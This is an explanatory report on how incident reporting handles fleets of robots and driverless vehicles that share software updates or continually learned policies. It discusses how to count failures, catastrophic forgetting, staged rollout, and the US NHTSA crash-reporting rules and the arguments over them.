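# Incident reporting for fleets of continually learning robots and shared software updates

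## Why do shared software and shared learning trouble incident reporting?

Incident reporting is the practice of telling an authority, a manufacturer or a public database that a machine has failed in use or come close to failing. Aviation, rail, medicine and nuclear power all depend on it. A typical report describes one event involving one machine, such as a particular aircraft at a particular airport on a particular day. This format suits robots poorly when they work as a *fleet*, a set of robots that run common software or a common learned policy under one maker's or operator's control. (A *policy* is the learned function that turns a robot's observations into actions.) A change to the shared software changes every robot that receives it, so one mistake can appear in thousands of places at once, and a form designed for single machines has no obvious field for recording a shared mistake.

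### What a report is for

A report can warn other operators about a shared danger, and it gives investigators facts they can use to work out the cause. Combining similar reports yields a rate that shows whether the machines are getting safer. Reports also let a regulator check whether a company is meeting its legal duties, and step in if it isn't.

These goals often call for different designs. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting in nine US industries, from nuclear power to pesticides. They conclude that systems rarely aim both at learning and at holding companies to account. People will not volunteer information they expect to be fined for. US aviation avoids this problem partly by having an agency other than the regulator receive reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that the space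 agency NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Wei and Heim also count at least eight voluntary schemes that the FAA runs for aviation workers, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and technicians.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, collects reports of single crashes partly to find flaws that many vehicles share. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, first issued in 2021, requires named makers, developers and operators of automated road vehicles to report certain crashes. Private owners have no such duty. NHTSA checks the reports for signs of a safety defect, and if it finds one it can order a remedy or get the vehicles off public roads. It also publishes most of the data. In a May 2026 notice, NHTSA described these crash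 reports as a primary source of information on potential defects. Similarly, under its early-warning scheme for motor vehicles in general, a trend in makers' reports can lead NHTSA to open a defect investigation.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list the purpose of incident reporting as an unsettled question for AI systems in general. They point out that a report meant to support causal analysis needs different information from one that only flags a case for follow-up. A warning has to be quick and can be vague about causes. An incident rate is of little use unless everyone counts the same thing and somebody records how much the machines were used.

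### Twelve robots off the kerb

A hypothetical company operates 1,000 delivery robots on city pavements. On Monday it sends them all a software update, and by Friday 12 have driven off the kerb into the road. Nobody is hurt, nothing breaks, and passers-by lift the robots back. How many incidents has the company had?

Each drop off the kerb is an *event*, meaning one occurrence at one robot (one *unit* of the fleet), at one place and time. Suppose the update made the robots misjudge the edge of the pavement in low sun. That misjudgement is a *defect*, a flaw in a product that can produce events, whether or not it has yet done so in a given unit. Low sun is the *trigger*, the outside situation in which the defect shows itself. Monday's software is a *version*, an identifiable state of the software, or of the policy's parameters, as installed on a unit at a given time. The 12 events together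 are a *fleet-level failure* because they stem from something many units share. The defect on its own is also a fleet-level failure. The other 988 robots have the same defect but haven't yet met a kerb in low sun.

Under one widely used definition, the company has had no incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), under which an "AI incident" must lead to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. Something that "could plausibly lead to" such harm is an "AI hazard". The coding rules in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that pools records from three public collections of AI incidents, also exclude any record in which no harm occurred.

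Other rules include near misses, and a robot sitting in a traffic lane can fairly be called one. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from press reports, covers any "harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. By that definition, the company has had 12 incidents. The database's editors saw early on that systems that repeat the same failure would produce too many events to index by hand. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) therefore proposed the "variant" in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. A variant is an incident with the same causative factors, similar harms and the same system as one already on file. Monday's update would then count as one incident with eleven variants, which is close to counting causes.

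The figure of 1,000 comes from vehicle recall law. In a *recall*, a maker tells owners that a product is defective and offers a remedy. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) requires one report for each safety-related defect, within five working days of the decision that the defect exists. If the delivery robots were motor vehicles, the company would have to state how many units potentially contain the defect and what percentage it estimates actually do. For a fault in a version that every robot runs, those figures would be 1,000 and 100 percent. The 12 kerb drops would appear in the chronology of events that led to the company's decision.

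These answers are less contradictory than they look. Wei and Heim classify failures by how far a risk has materialised. A hazard is a condition of the system, a situation arises when that condition meets the outside world, a near miss could have caused harm, and a harm event did. On that scale, the week had one hazard, 1,000 robots operating in the street with it, 12 near misses and no harm events. Each count is sound for some purpose. A regulator deciding how many robots need a remedy needs the 1,000, while an engineer looking for the fault can treat the 12 as a single problem. But comparing companies' totals is misleading if one files 12 reports and another files one for the same sort of week.

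Even an agreed count shows little about danger without *exposure*, the amount of use in which failures could have occurred. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". For robots it might be miles, hours or task attempts, and it has to be counted separately for each version. Suppose each of the 1,000 robots passed 40 kerbs a day for five days. With 200,000 chances to fall, 12 falls are 6 per 100,000. If only 50 robots had gone out that week, the same 12 falls would be 120 per 100,000, a rate twenty times as high. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a raw count mixes together how readily people report, how widely a system is deployed and how often it does harm per use. The US crash data have this limitation, because NHTSA does not require companies to submit the size of their fleets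 or the distance driven, and it cautions that its crash counts are not adjusted for either.

### Why a worn part is easier

By contrast, wheel bearings wear out at different times in different robots, because wear depends on load, distance and weather. A report on one robot with a worn bearing is therefore a fair description of what went wrong. Replacing the bearing fixes that robot, and the other 999 are in much the same state as they were the day before.

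The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation*, issued in 2002 as guidance for medical devices in the US, observes that software, unlike hardware, does not wear out, and that it is easy to make thousands of copies that function exactly like the original. Any flaw in the original is therefore in the copies too. The guidance adds that software fails without warning, that a program's many branches can hide a defect until long after release, and that small changes to the code can cause large problems elsewhere in it. Of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998, the FDA attributed 242 to software. In 192 of those, or 79 percent, the defect was introduced by a change made after the product was first produced and distributed. These figures are old and don't cover learned policies, but they show the same pattern as the kerb example, in which an update introduced a fault into a product that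 had worked.

People lose a lot of information if they read such failures one at a time. Suppose worn bearings send an average of one robot in the fleet off the kerb each week, and that these failures are independent. The chance of exactly *k* such events in a week is then roughly e⁻¹/*k*!, the Poisson formula for an average of one, and the chance of 12 or more is about 8 in 10 billion. Twelve in one week is therefore very strong evidence of a shared cause, though it doesn't show what that cause is. The update is the obvious candidate, but a week of ice across the whole city would have the same effect. Nobody will notice the pattern if the 12 reports go to different offices, each with a plausible explanation for one robot.

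Hardware defects can also be shared, as with a bad batch of axles. The recall rule's question about percentages makes sense there, since some axles in the batch may be sound. With software, the percentage will usually be 100 among the units running the faulty version. The remedy is often another update, as it has been in recalls of driverless-car software, and this update goes out through the same channel that spread the defect and may introduce a new one.

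### What continual learning adds

In the kerb example, the update went out on a Monday, so the company could compare the week before with the week after, identify the version and withdraw it. With *continual learning*, which means updating a policy during deployment from experience gathered in use, there may be no such date. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 two-armed robots pooled their experience in a shared policy that kept changing while they worked, and robots on the same task could be running different versions of it at the same time.

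If the delivery fleet learned in this way, its 12 robots might leave the kerb under 12 different versions of the policy. No release note would mention a change in how the robots see kerbs, because the change would come from training on a great many recorded trips, without any engineer deciding to make it. By the time anyone files a report, the policy that failed may no longer be running on any robot. In the 96-robot system, failures contribute to this turnover because the training procedure uses failed attempts to choose which successful ones to learn from next. That system's largest run lasted less than eight hours, while NHTSA allows five days for reports of the most severe crashes and up to about a month for the rest. Those deadlines make sense when the vehicle in the report changes little after the crash.

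Replacing a policy doesn't necessarily fix it, because the new version normally starts from the previous one's parameters and may well inherit the fault. A single defect can then persist through a long series of versions, which makes it unclear which version was the first or last affected. Editors of incident databases already have a similar problem. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) lists uncertain timing as one of their main difficulties, along with "multiplicity", the large number of near-identical events.

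A fleet without dated releases can still keep some records. The software behind the 96 robots attached the policy version to every set of actions it sent back, so an investigator could in principle learn which version was running at the time. But an incident report may omit this detail, because the system's name and version is not among the seven mandatory items of the 29 in the framework by Perset and colleagues.

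Anyone reporting on such fleets has to decide what is reportable and what counts as one cause. A rule may require reports only of injuries, or also of near misses, or even of defects that have not yet produced an event anywhere. Two failures are easy to attribute to one cause when both robots were running the same version in the same low sun. It is harder to decide whether the cause is the same when two robots fail alike under successive versions of a learning policy, or when they fail under one version for what may be unrelated reasons.

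It is also unclear how to count incidents, even for ordinary breakdowns. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports 30 fault incidents on 22 robots during its largest run, mostly computing, network and hardware trouble. Four robots stopped within two minutes of one another when host memory ran out. The researchers grouped incidents that began within two minutes of each other, which reduced the count to 19, and a wider window could have lowered it further. Counts can differ far more for widely used software. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm in 2025. They found 12 matching entries, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether repeats of one failure are one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model spread over many separate deployments,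 but they leave both questions open.

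## How does one change alter many robots at once?

The delivery company in the kerb example changed its fleet in the simplest way, by sending every robot a new release on a known date. A fleet can also change because its maker keeps retraining a shared policy on pooled experience, or because something outside the robots changes, such as a map, a cloud service or a supplier's model. Some of these changes give each robot a new version number, but those that leave no record on the robot are easy to miss in an incident report.

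### A release with a date

In a conventional release, engineers build one version, test it, number it and send it to the fleet. Each robot downloads the file, including any faults, and usually installs it while idle.

In June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled more than 3,800 cars, nearly its whole US fleet. Its cars had driven into motorway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). The software could not recognise these zones or closed ramps, and NHTSA said that every recalled car had the fault, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). There was about one known event for every 300 cars with the fault. The latest release may not have introduced the fault, because the software may never have been able to recognise a closed ramp.

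### Training on pooled experience

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, an October 2026 paper from Tsinghua University and the Chinese companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, describes in detail how a fleet's own work can retrain its policy. The researchers call the method Collective Experience Learning. It starts from a policy that people have already taught a task, first by demonstration and then by taking over when a robot was about to fail. After that, nobody shows the robots what to do, and the policy improves through a loop:

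1. Each robot attempts its task at its own pace, without waiting for the others.
2. An operator marks the attempt as a success or a failure and resets the scene. The system keeps recent successes in a shared store. It never trains the policy to copy movements from a failed attempt.
3. After a failure, the system takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the end. It searches the store for successes that passed through a similar situation and keeps the ten closest matches, with a second of movement added on either side.
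4. Training continues on the stored successes, with extra weight on the matched segments.
5. After every 500 training steps, the new parameters go to the cloud servers that compute the robots' movements.

The weighting follows a short rule. After each search, the system updates the weight *w* of every one-second piece of a successful recording:

*w*(new) = 0.88 × *w*(old) + *f*

Here *f* is the fraction of the piece that lies inside a matched segment, from 0 to 1. The chance of training on a piece is proportional to its weight. New recordings start with a weight of 0.5. The weight rises towards 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8.3, if the piece matches failure after failure, and falls towards zero if it matches none. Training therefore concentrates on the fleet's current failures, so a run of failures at one robot can change how all the others move an hour later.

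The researchers tested the resulting policies on two robots not used in training, with 120 trials for each of five tasks: arranging flowers, folding clothes, charging a phone, assembling a stool and packing a phone in its box. Success rates ranged from 93.3 to 99.2 percent. The rate for phone packing, the only task that used all 96 robots, rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent. The rate for phone charging, which used 16 robots, rose from 60.0 to 97.5 percent.

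These figures measure task success, not harm. A stool-assembly trial counts as a failure if the robot pokes the table, drops the screwdriver, or makes no progress for more than 25 seconds. The paper gives no rate of injury or damage. The robots also worked in a sheltered setting, a single site where operators watched for danger and reset each scene.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), a second group with AgiBot researchers, used a similar loop in *Learning while Deploying* to train a broader policy on 16 robots. The policy covered eight tasks, including restocking shop shelves, making tea and packing shoes. They sent the latest version to every robot after each 50 training steps. Four hours of this brought the average score to 0.95, on a scale that gives partial credit for the longer tasks. One limitation they list is that the method does not explicitly model safety.

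### Several versions at the same time

The robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* can run different versions at once because they get their movements from a pool of cloud servers. Each robot sends camera images to the pool, and any server can return the next second or so of movement. New parameters reach the servers while the robots are working, so two servers can briefly hold different versions. In principle, a robot could change versions halfway through packing a phone, so the version applies to each second or so of movement rather than to the robot. A run that completes the 10,000-step training schedule would produce 20 versions in seven or eight hours.

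In *SOP* (2026), an earlier AgiBot system, each robot fetches new parameters within seconds to tens of seconds but installs them only at a safe point, such as the gap between two attempts. Each attempt therefore runs on a single version, which makes it much easier to establish what was running when something went wrong. Robots still switch versions at different moments because they finish their attempts at different times.

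Robots that share a policy can still perform differently. During the 96-robot run, robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their attempts, while robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs. The researchers point out that robots of the same model can differ in hardware and calibration. A defect that every robot has may therefore cause failures in only part of the fleet, and look at first like a fault in a few machines.

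### Updates that make robots worse

Software engineers call it a regression when an update breaks something that used to work. Learned policies are prone to a severe kind called catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task changes parameters that an old task relied on. *Information-Theoretic Constraints for Continual Vision-Language-Action Alignment* (2026) attributes much of this forgetting to a gradual drift in the links between a policy's visual input, its instructions and the movements it produces.

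In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting on real robot arms. They trained one policy on five tasks in turn, then tested it on all five, with scores from 0 to 100. For comparison, they trained separate policies on one task each. They also repeated the sequence with *replay*, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training on new ones.

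| Training | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task only | 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 52 | 85 | 86.9 |
| Five tasks in turn | 20 | 0 | 20 | 32 | 85 | 31.4 |
| Five tasks in turn, with replay | 100 | 95 | 100 | 96 | 95 | 97.2 |

A company that tested only the newest task would have seen a score of 85, the same as a policy trained on that task alone, and could have released an update that left its robots unable to do the second task. Replay prevented this loss even when the store held only 2 percent of the recordings, as long as the old examples came up often enough in training. When they made up only 5 percent of training batches, earlier tasks still lost 21 points on average.

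*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that, in simulation, large policies that had already learned from broad datasets forgot almost nothing with enough replay. When little old data was stored for replay, they forgot far less than small policies did. Without replay, the same large policies lost about 70 percentage points or more on earlier tasks in one set of tests. Both papers therefore support replay and warn against training without it, although their titles suggest more disagreement. Zhu and colleagues note that the tasks in such tests resemble one another and may overlap with what the policy saw in its original training, which is a reason to trust the simulated results less. In the simulations, skills that seemed lost came back after brief retraining, so a company that notices the loss may be able to reverse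 it quickly.

A small loss on one task is harder to notice because the average score can still rise. Wang and colleagues compared their method with an older one that relies on human corrections. The older method raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.85, but its tea-making score fell from 0.64 to 0.60. A drop that small may be due to chance, and a company would need many more tea-making trials to find out.

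The regressions in *Learning from Fleet Experience* came instead from too little experience or experience that was too narrow. When only eight robots contributed, phone packing fell from 79.2 to 70.8 percent and stool assembly from 81.7 to 75.0 percent. Each figure comes from 120 trials, so drops of that size could be due to chance. With four robots, phone packing fell to 50.8 percent, a drop that chance does not plausibly explain. The training method also mattered. With 16 robots, phone packing improved to 86.7 percent, but switching off the search for matching successes lowered it to 64.2 percent, well below where it had started.

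The worst case came from the earlier stage, when people were still correcting the robots. Training on corrections from a single robot reduced stool assembly on the two test robots from 63.3 percent to 1.7 percent. The researchers suggest that the policy may have adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. This is a serious hazard for a fleet because, if one robot or site dominates the shared store, an update that suits that site could disable a skill everywhere else.

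### Shared services

A robot's behaviour can also change while its installed software stays the same. If the delivery company's street map wrongly marks a kerb as a ramp, every robot that uses that crossing will try to drive down the kerb. If robots call remote staff when they are unsure, an outage of the call system can leave many robots waiting in awkward places at once. Correcting the map or restoring the call system fixes the problem for all the robots, again without changing the robots themselves.

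A policy that runs in the cloud creates the same dependence. The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* relied on six cloud servers and a single link between the site and the data centre. The paper reports that the fleet lost 1.3 percent of its working time to faults local to the robots. That figure includes no failure of the shared servers or the link, which could have stopped all 96 robots.

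On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" and were still investigating its cause the next day, Reuters (2026) reported. Apollo Go's customer service staff spoke of network problems, according to EVMagz, but Baidu had not yet given an official cause. Either a failed shared service or a fault in software installed on every car could explain why so many stopped together, and the two would need different remedies. The OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, records the whole outage as one event.

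### One supplier, several makers

Few robot makers train a policy from scratch. The AgiBot machines in *Learning from Fleet Experience* started from π0, a general-purpose model by the US company Physical Intelligence. Zhu and colleagues used arms from a different maker, which ran π0.5, the successor to π0. A flaw in such a model could reach several makers' robots, even though they share no fleet and perhaps no customers.

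Each maker normally fine-tunes the supplier's model on its own tasks, which may remove a flaw, hide it or leave it unchanged. Some designs make a flaw more likely to persist. Wang and colleagues updated only the part of the policy that generates movements while their robots were working, and kept the part that interprets images and instructions fixed. If the fixed part misjudged glass doors, for example, every later version would inherit the error unless the movement part learned to compensate.

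These are laboratory uses, and none of the three papers reports a defect that passed from one maker to another. If one did, each maker would see only the events in its own fleet. The supplier might not learn of any events unless its customers reported them.

### Robots that learn separately

In *federated learning*, robots improve a shared policy without uploading their recordings. Each robot or site trains a copy of the policy on its own data and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a server, which combines them, most simply by averaging them, and returns the result. The main difficulty, as *ForgeVLA* (2026) explains, is that updates diverge when local data differ, and robots differ a great deal in their tasks, bodies and surroundings.

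Averaging robots' updates can do real damage. Suppose half the robots have learned to reach round an obstacle on the left and half on the right. Averaging the two may send the arm straight into it. *FedDRMan* (Pal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by grouping participants whose updates are compatible and keeping a lasting model for each group. In simulation, its best mean success rate was 80.7 percent, 11.6 points above the strongest competing method tested. The drawback is that the fleet now has a separate current policy for each group instead of a single one.

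In *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026), the robots in a fleet share only a starting point, and each quickly adapts its own policy from there. The paper's examples include service robots that work in different buildings. After a few days, each robot may have different parameters. A version number would then identify the starting point, but investigators would also need a history of the robot's own adaptation to know which policy was running when it failed.

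One safety advantage of this separation is that a bad habit a robot picks up locally stays with that robot, as long as its changes don't feed back into the shared part. A defect in the starting point can still reach all the robots, and may look different in each. How often either happens in practice is unknown, because the field is young and works mostly in simulation. *FLAME* (Bou Betran, Longhini and colleagues, 2025), the first benchmark for federated learning in robot manipulation, draws its 160,000 demonstrations from simulated environments.

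### Staged rollout

The usual defence against a bad update is a *staged rollout*, in which a company installs the update on a small part of the fleet first and extends it to more robots if no problem appears. The delivery company could have put Monday's update on 20 of its 1,000 robots. Those 20 would need to work in the same mix of streets, weather and hours as the rest, since a group that went out only at midday would never encounter low sun. The company would decide in advance which results would halt the rollout, then compare the 20 with the other 980 over the same days. If nothing went wrong, it might install the update on 200 robots and then on all of them. Whether 20 robots would reveal a rare defect depends on how much exposure they accumulate.

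Staging also protects against faulty changes to shared services if the company can direct some robots to the new map or server and keep the others on the old one. This doesn't work if the robots share a pool of cloud servers and any robot's request may go to any server. The company would have to assign each robot a version to keep the trial and comparison groups separate.

Continual learning makes staging harder because each version is soon replaced. At 20 versions in seven or eight hours, a new one appears every 21 to 24 minutes. Each robot in the 96-robot run finished an attempt about every four minutes, so a trial group of five would complete no more than about 30 attempts before the next version arrived. Wang and colleagues send each new policy to the whole fleet without a trial group. This makes sense in research that needs fresh experience from the latest policy, but in a commercial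 fleet it would expose every customer to each mistake.

A company can avoid this by separating learning from release. Training continues in the background, and engineers periodically take a snapshot, test it on every task the robots are supposed to know, and install it in stages as an ordinary numbered version. The robots would then run slightly older policies, which may lower their success rate only modestly, judging by a 16-robot test of phone packing in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. Success was 75.0 percent when new parameters were sent out every 100 training steps, 86.7 percent at every 500, and 80.0 percent at every 1,500. The test did not cover delays of days or weeks, which a careful rollout might need.

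### Rollback and fleet-wide stop

A *rollback* reinstalls an earlier version of the software. This is possible only if the company kept that version and it still works with the current maps, servers and hardware. A rollback also removes the newer version's improvements, including fixes for other faults. If the fault is in a shared service, the company has to restore that service rather than reinstall the robots' software.

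Restoring the old parameters may not permanently remove a fault from a learning fleet. The shared store still holds recordings from when the faulty policy was running, and training on them may produce the same fault again. Labelling each attempt as a success or failure offers little protection, because a robot can complete its task while doing something dangerous along the way. Engineers would need to set those recordings aside, or at least check them, before resuming training. In a federated fleet, they would also have to decide what to do with the changes each robot has made to its own copy of the policy.

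When nobody yet knows what is wrong, a company may prefer to stop all its robots. But stopping them also changes the whole fleet at once, and it can be dangerous. The cars in Wuhan stopped without pulling over, some of them in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides (The Next Web, 2026). Videos showed other vehicles hitting some of them from behind, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), although police reported no injuries.

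A safe stop depends on what each robot is doing. A delivery robot on a crossing should reach the pavement first, and an arm that is pouring hot water should put the kettle down. Each robot needs to be able to stop safely without outside help, because the network that would carry the instructions may have failed.

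## Which failures of driverless vehicles must be reported?

Whether a company has to report an outage like Apollo Go's in Wuhan depends on what the rule covers. A rule that covers only injuries would not have required a report, since police reported no injuries. A rule about crashes would have required the company to report the stopped cars that other drivers hit. Only a rule about loss of function would have covered the whole outage.

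Rules for driverless vehicles use three kinds of threshold to decide which failures must be reported. A *harm threshold* requires a report when a crash injures somebody or damages something. A *behaviour threshold* requires one when the vehicle breaks a traffic law or drives dangerously, whatever the outcome. An *occurrence threshold* requires one when a listed safety-relevant event happens, such as an emergency manoeuvre, whether or not it involves damage. US federal reporting depends on harm, while new United Nations rules use a list of occurrences. Some US states have their own requirements, and in California a traffic violation can be enough to require a report.

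### The US crash threshold

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, requires the companies it names to report crashes on public roads in which an automated driving system or "Level 2" driver assistance was engaged. Automated driving systems do all of the driving in at least some conditions, while Level 2 systems steer and control speed as a human driver keeps watch.

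A crash is "any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user" or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The automated car counts as involved, even if it hits nothing itself, when its braking or steering contributes or allegedly contributes to a collision between two other vehicles.

The system counts as engaged if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of it. Without such a window, a crash could go uncounted because the system returned control to the driver a moment before impact. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. The window rarely matters for driverless taxis, because the system is driving all the time.

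For automated driving systems, the deadline depends on what the crash did:

| Outcome of the crash | When the report is due |
|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployment, a vehicle towed away, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within five calendar days |
| None of these, but damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month |
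| None of these and damage of $1,000 or less, but the automated car struck a vehicle or object, or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month |
| None of these and damage of $1,000 or less, where another vehicle struck the automated car | No report |

Both deadlines run from the day the company learns of the crash, so a monthly report can arrive 15 to 45 days later. The severe outcomes count whichever vehicle or person they affect, so an air bag that goes off in the other car is enough. For Level 2 systems, companies report only the outcomes in the first row, so a tow-away alone does not require a report.

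NHTSA added the $1,000 exemption in 2025 to filter out minor collisions in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated car. This is sensible for a car waiting at a red light, but it also affects cars that have stopped where they shouldn't. If the Wuhan outage had happened in a US city, a taxi stalled in a middle lane would not have needed a report, and neither would one that another driver tapped lightly from behind. A harder collision that set off an air bag would have needed one within five days. A hundred stalled cars could therefore have produced a few reports of rear-end collisions, or none.

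The Order also does not require a report when a driverless car drives illegally or dangerously without an impact, such as by running a red light or driving the wrong way down a street. When Waymo's cars drove into motorway construction zones, the Order required a report only if a crash followed. NHTSA can still investigate such events, which it finds through public complaints and press reports. Recall law applies whether or not there is a crash, but only once the maker has identified a defect.

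### A separate report for each crash

The Order requires a report "for each incident". Suppose an update makes a company's 1,000 driverless taxis turn corners too tightly, and in one week 40 of them scrape a parked car. The company must send NHTSA 40 reports. It may mention the update in all 40 descriptions, but the Order does not require a report on the scrapes as a group.

When NHTSA publishes the data, it adds one identifier to link reports of the same crash and another to link crashes that involve the same vehicle, according to its page about the Order. The vehicle identifier would help an analyst find a single car that keeps crashing because of a worn part, but neither identifier would connect the 40 taxis, which are different vehicles in different crashes. To connect them, the analyst would have to compare the dates, written descriptions and software versions, and companies may ask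 to keep the versions and parts of the descriptions confidential.

The Order also has different rules for updating reports of minor crashes. If a company learns something materially new about a crash it reported within five days, it must send an updated report the following month. It does not have to update monthly reports. The 40 scrapes would be reported monthly, so if engineers found in August that a software update had caused July's scrapes, the Order would not require the company to tell NHTSA. Any duty to do so would come from recall law. Crash reports are therefore least likely to identify the cause when a software update causes many small crashes.

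The 2025 amendment reduced one kind of double counting. Previously, a car's maker, operator and software supplier might all have had to report the same crash. Now one report is enough unless another company has materially different information.

### Burden, noise and underreporting

In March 2026 NHTSA asked for public comments on collecting these reports for another three years. It received 14 comments, four of them from one person. Most commenters supported the extension but wanted changes, and they disagreed about whether the reporting threshold covers too many incidents or too few.

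Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, supported the extension but argued that companies can avoid learning about crashes. The duty to report begins when a company has "notice" of a crash. NHTSA defines notice broadly, as information from any source and in any form, verified or not. A company that doesn't collect crash data from its cars may still have no notice. Consumer Reports cited a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to send crash data. It learned of one crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other after a month, when investigators contacted it. Consumer Reports wants any maker technically able to monitor its vehicles to have a duty to find and report crashes.

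The Ford example is strong evidence of underreporting for privately owned cars with driver assistance, but weaker evidence for driverless taxis, whose operators watch their fleets closely and usually get detailed data at once. NHTSA makes this distinction too, and warns that a maker with good data links may report more crashes than one without them simply because it knows about more. A comparison between a taxi fleet and a carmaker could therefore favour the company that monitors its vehicles less closely.

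The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents makers of most vehicles sold in the US, objected to continuing the Order in its current form, mainly because of the burden. NHTSA expects about 110 companies to file 9,574 reports and updates a year, at two hours each, or roughly 19,200 hours in total. The Alliance replied that the number of reports is the wrong measure, because a maker has to examine every crash it hears about to decide whether the Order applies. It noted that makers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022 under the older early-warning scheme, though not all involved cars with driver assistance.

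The Alliance is right that NHTSA's estimate leaves out this screening. The Alliance didn't say how long each case takes, but at 15 minutes each, 18,000 cases would add 4,500 hours, just under a quarter of NHTSA's total. Most of that work would fall on makers of ordinary cars with driver assistance. NHTSA assumes that developers and operators of automated driving systems monitor all their crashes anyway.

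The Alliance also argued that the data are too noisy to be useful. It asked NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports and to drop crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. It added that even a small bump can cost more than $1,000 when a car carries expensive sensors, so the existing limit filters out fewer crashes than it seems to. NHTSA kept both kinds of report. It said that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations, and it had already excluded the minor crashes it considers least useful, those in which another vehicle does the striking. Fleets have a further reason to keep reporting low-damage crashes, because a cluster of them after an update could be the first sign of a fault that will later hurt somebody.

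The Alliance also wanted to shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, as in a UN regulation on driver assistance. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 140 metres in five seconds and 830 metres in 30. At that speed, a driver who takes over from a failing system 200 metres before a crash would be outside the shorter window. NHTSA kept 30 seconds to allow for the handover and for drivers who are unsure whether they or the car is in control.

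In its May 2026 reply, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, NHTSA rejected the proposed changes. It said that requiring near-miss reports would increase the burden on industry, but did not estimate by how much. It also declined to collect the distance each fleet drives. The Alliance had criticised the crash data for lacking such a measure, but had not asked NHTSA to add mileage. NHTSA answered that the Order is an early-warning system that was never meant for comparing companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates.

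This reasoning works better for severe crashes than for software faults. A fatal crash justifies an investigation however many miles the fleet has driven, but a rise in minor crashes is hard to interpret without mileage figures, which NHTSA would have to request.

The Order runs until April 2028. NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance to comment on what companies must report. In a January 2026 Consumer Reports survey of 2,228 US adults, 89 percent said companies should have to report collisions and other incidents that jeopardise safety. The question combined the two, so the result doesn't show how many people want reports of incidents without a collision.

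### Reporting bad driving

A US state can require more reporting than NHTSA does. Under California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can, from July 2026, issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, even if there was no crash. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

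This approach misses violations that happen when no officer is present. A fleet that works mostly at night, or in a district with few patrols, will receive fewer notices than one that drives just as badly where there are more police. The number of notices is therefore a poor measure of how often a fleet breaks the law. Even one notice can still be a valuable warning, since it may reveal a fault that every car in the fleet has.

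Companies could report violations from their own recordings instead, but a car may not detect its own mistake. If the software fails to recognise a stop sign, its log will show a car driving normally through a junction. Somebody has to review the video, or run a second program over it, to find the violation. A crash is much easier to detect, because sensors register the impact and the other driver usually complains. This is an advantage of NHTSA's definition, which the agency designed to be objective so that companies would make few judgement calls.

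Near misses raise a similar difficulty. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on indicators that might warn of danger before a crash. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises the results. The researchers tested how well simple measurements could distinguish crashes from normal driving, using driving recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that, given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance measure would pick out the crash about 88 times in 100.

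That is good enough to help a company search its own data. But as a legal threshold, it would flag a huge number of harmless moments even with a small error rate, because normal driving is vastly more common than crashing. Such indicators also measure only how close a car comes to others, so they would miss one that runs a red light at an empty junction.

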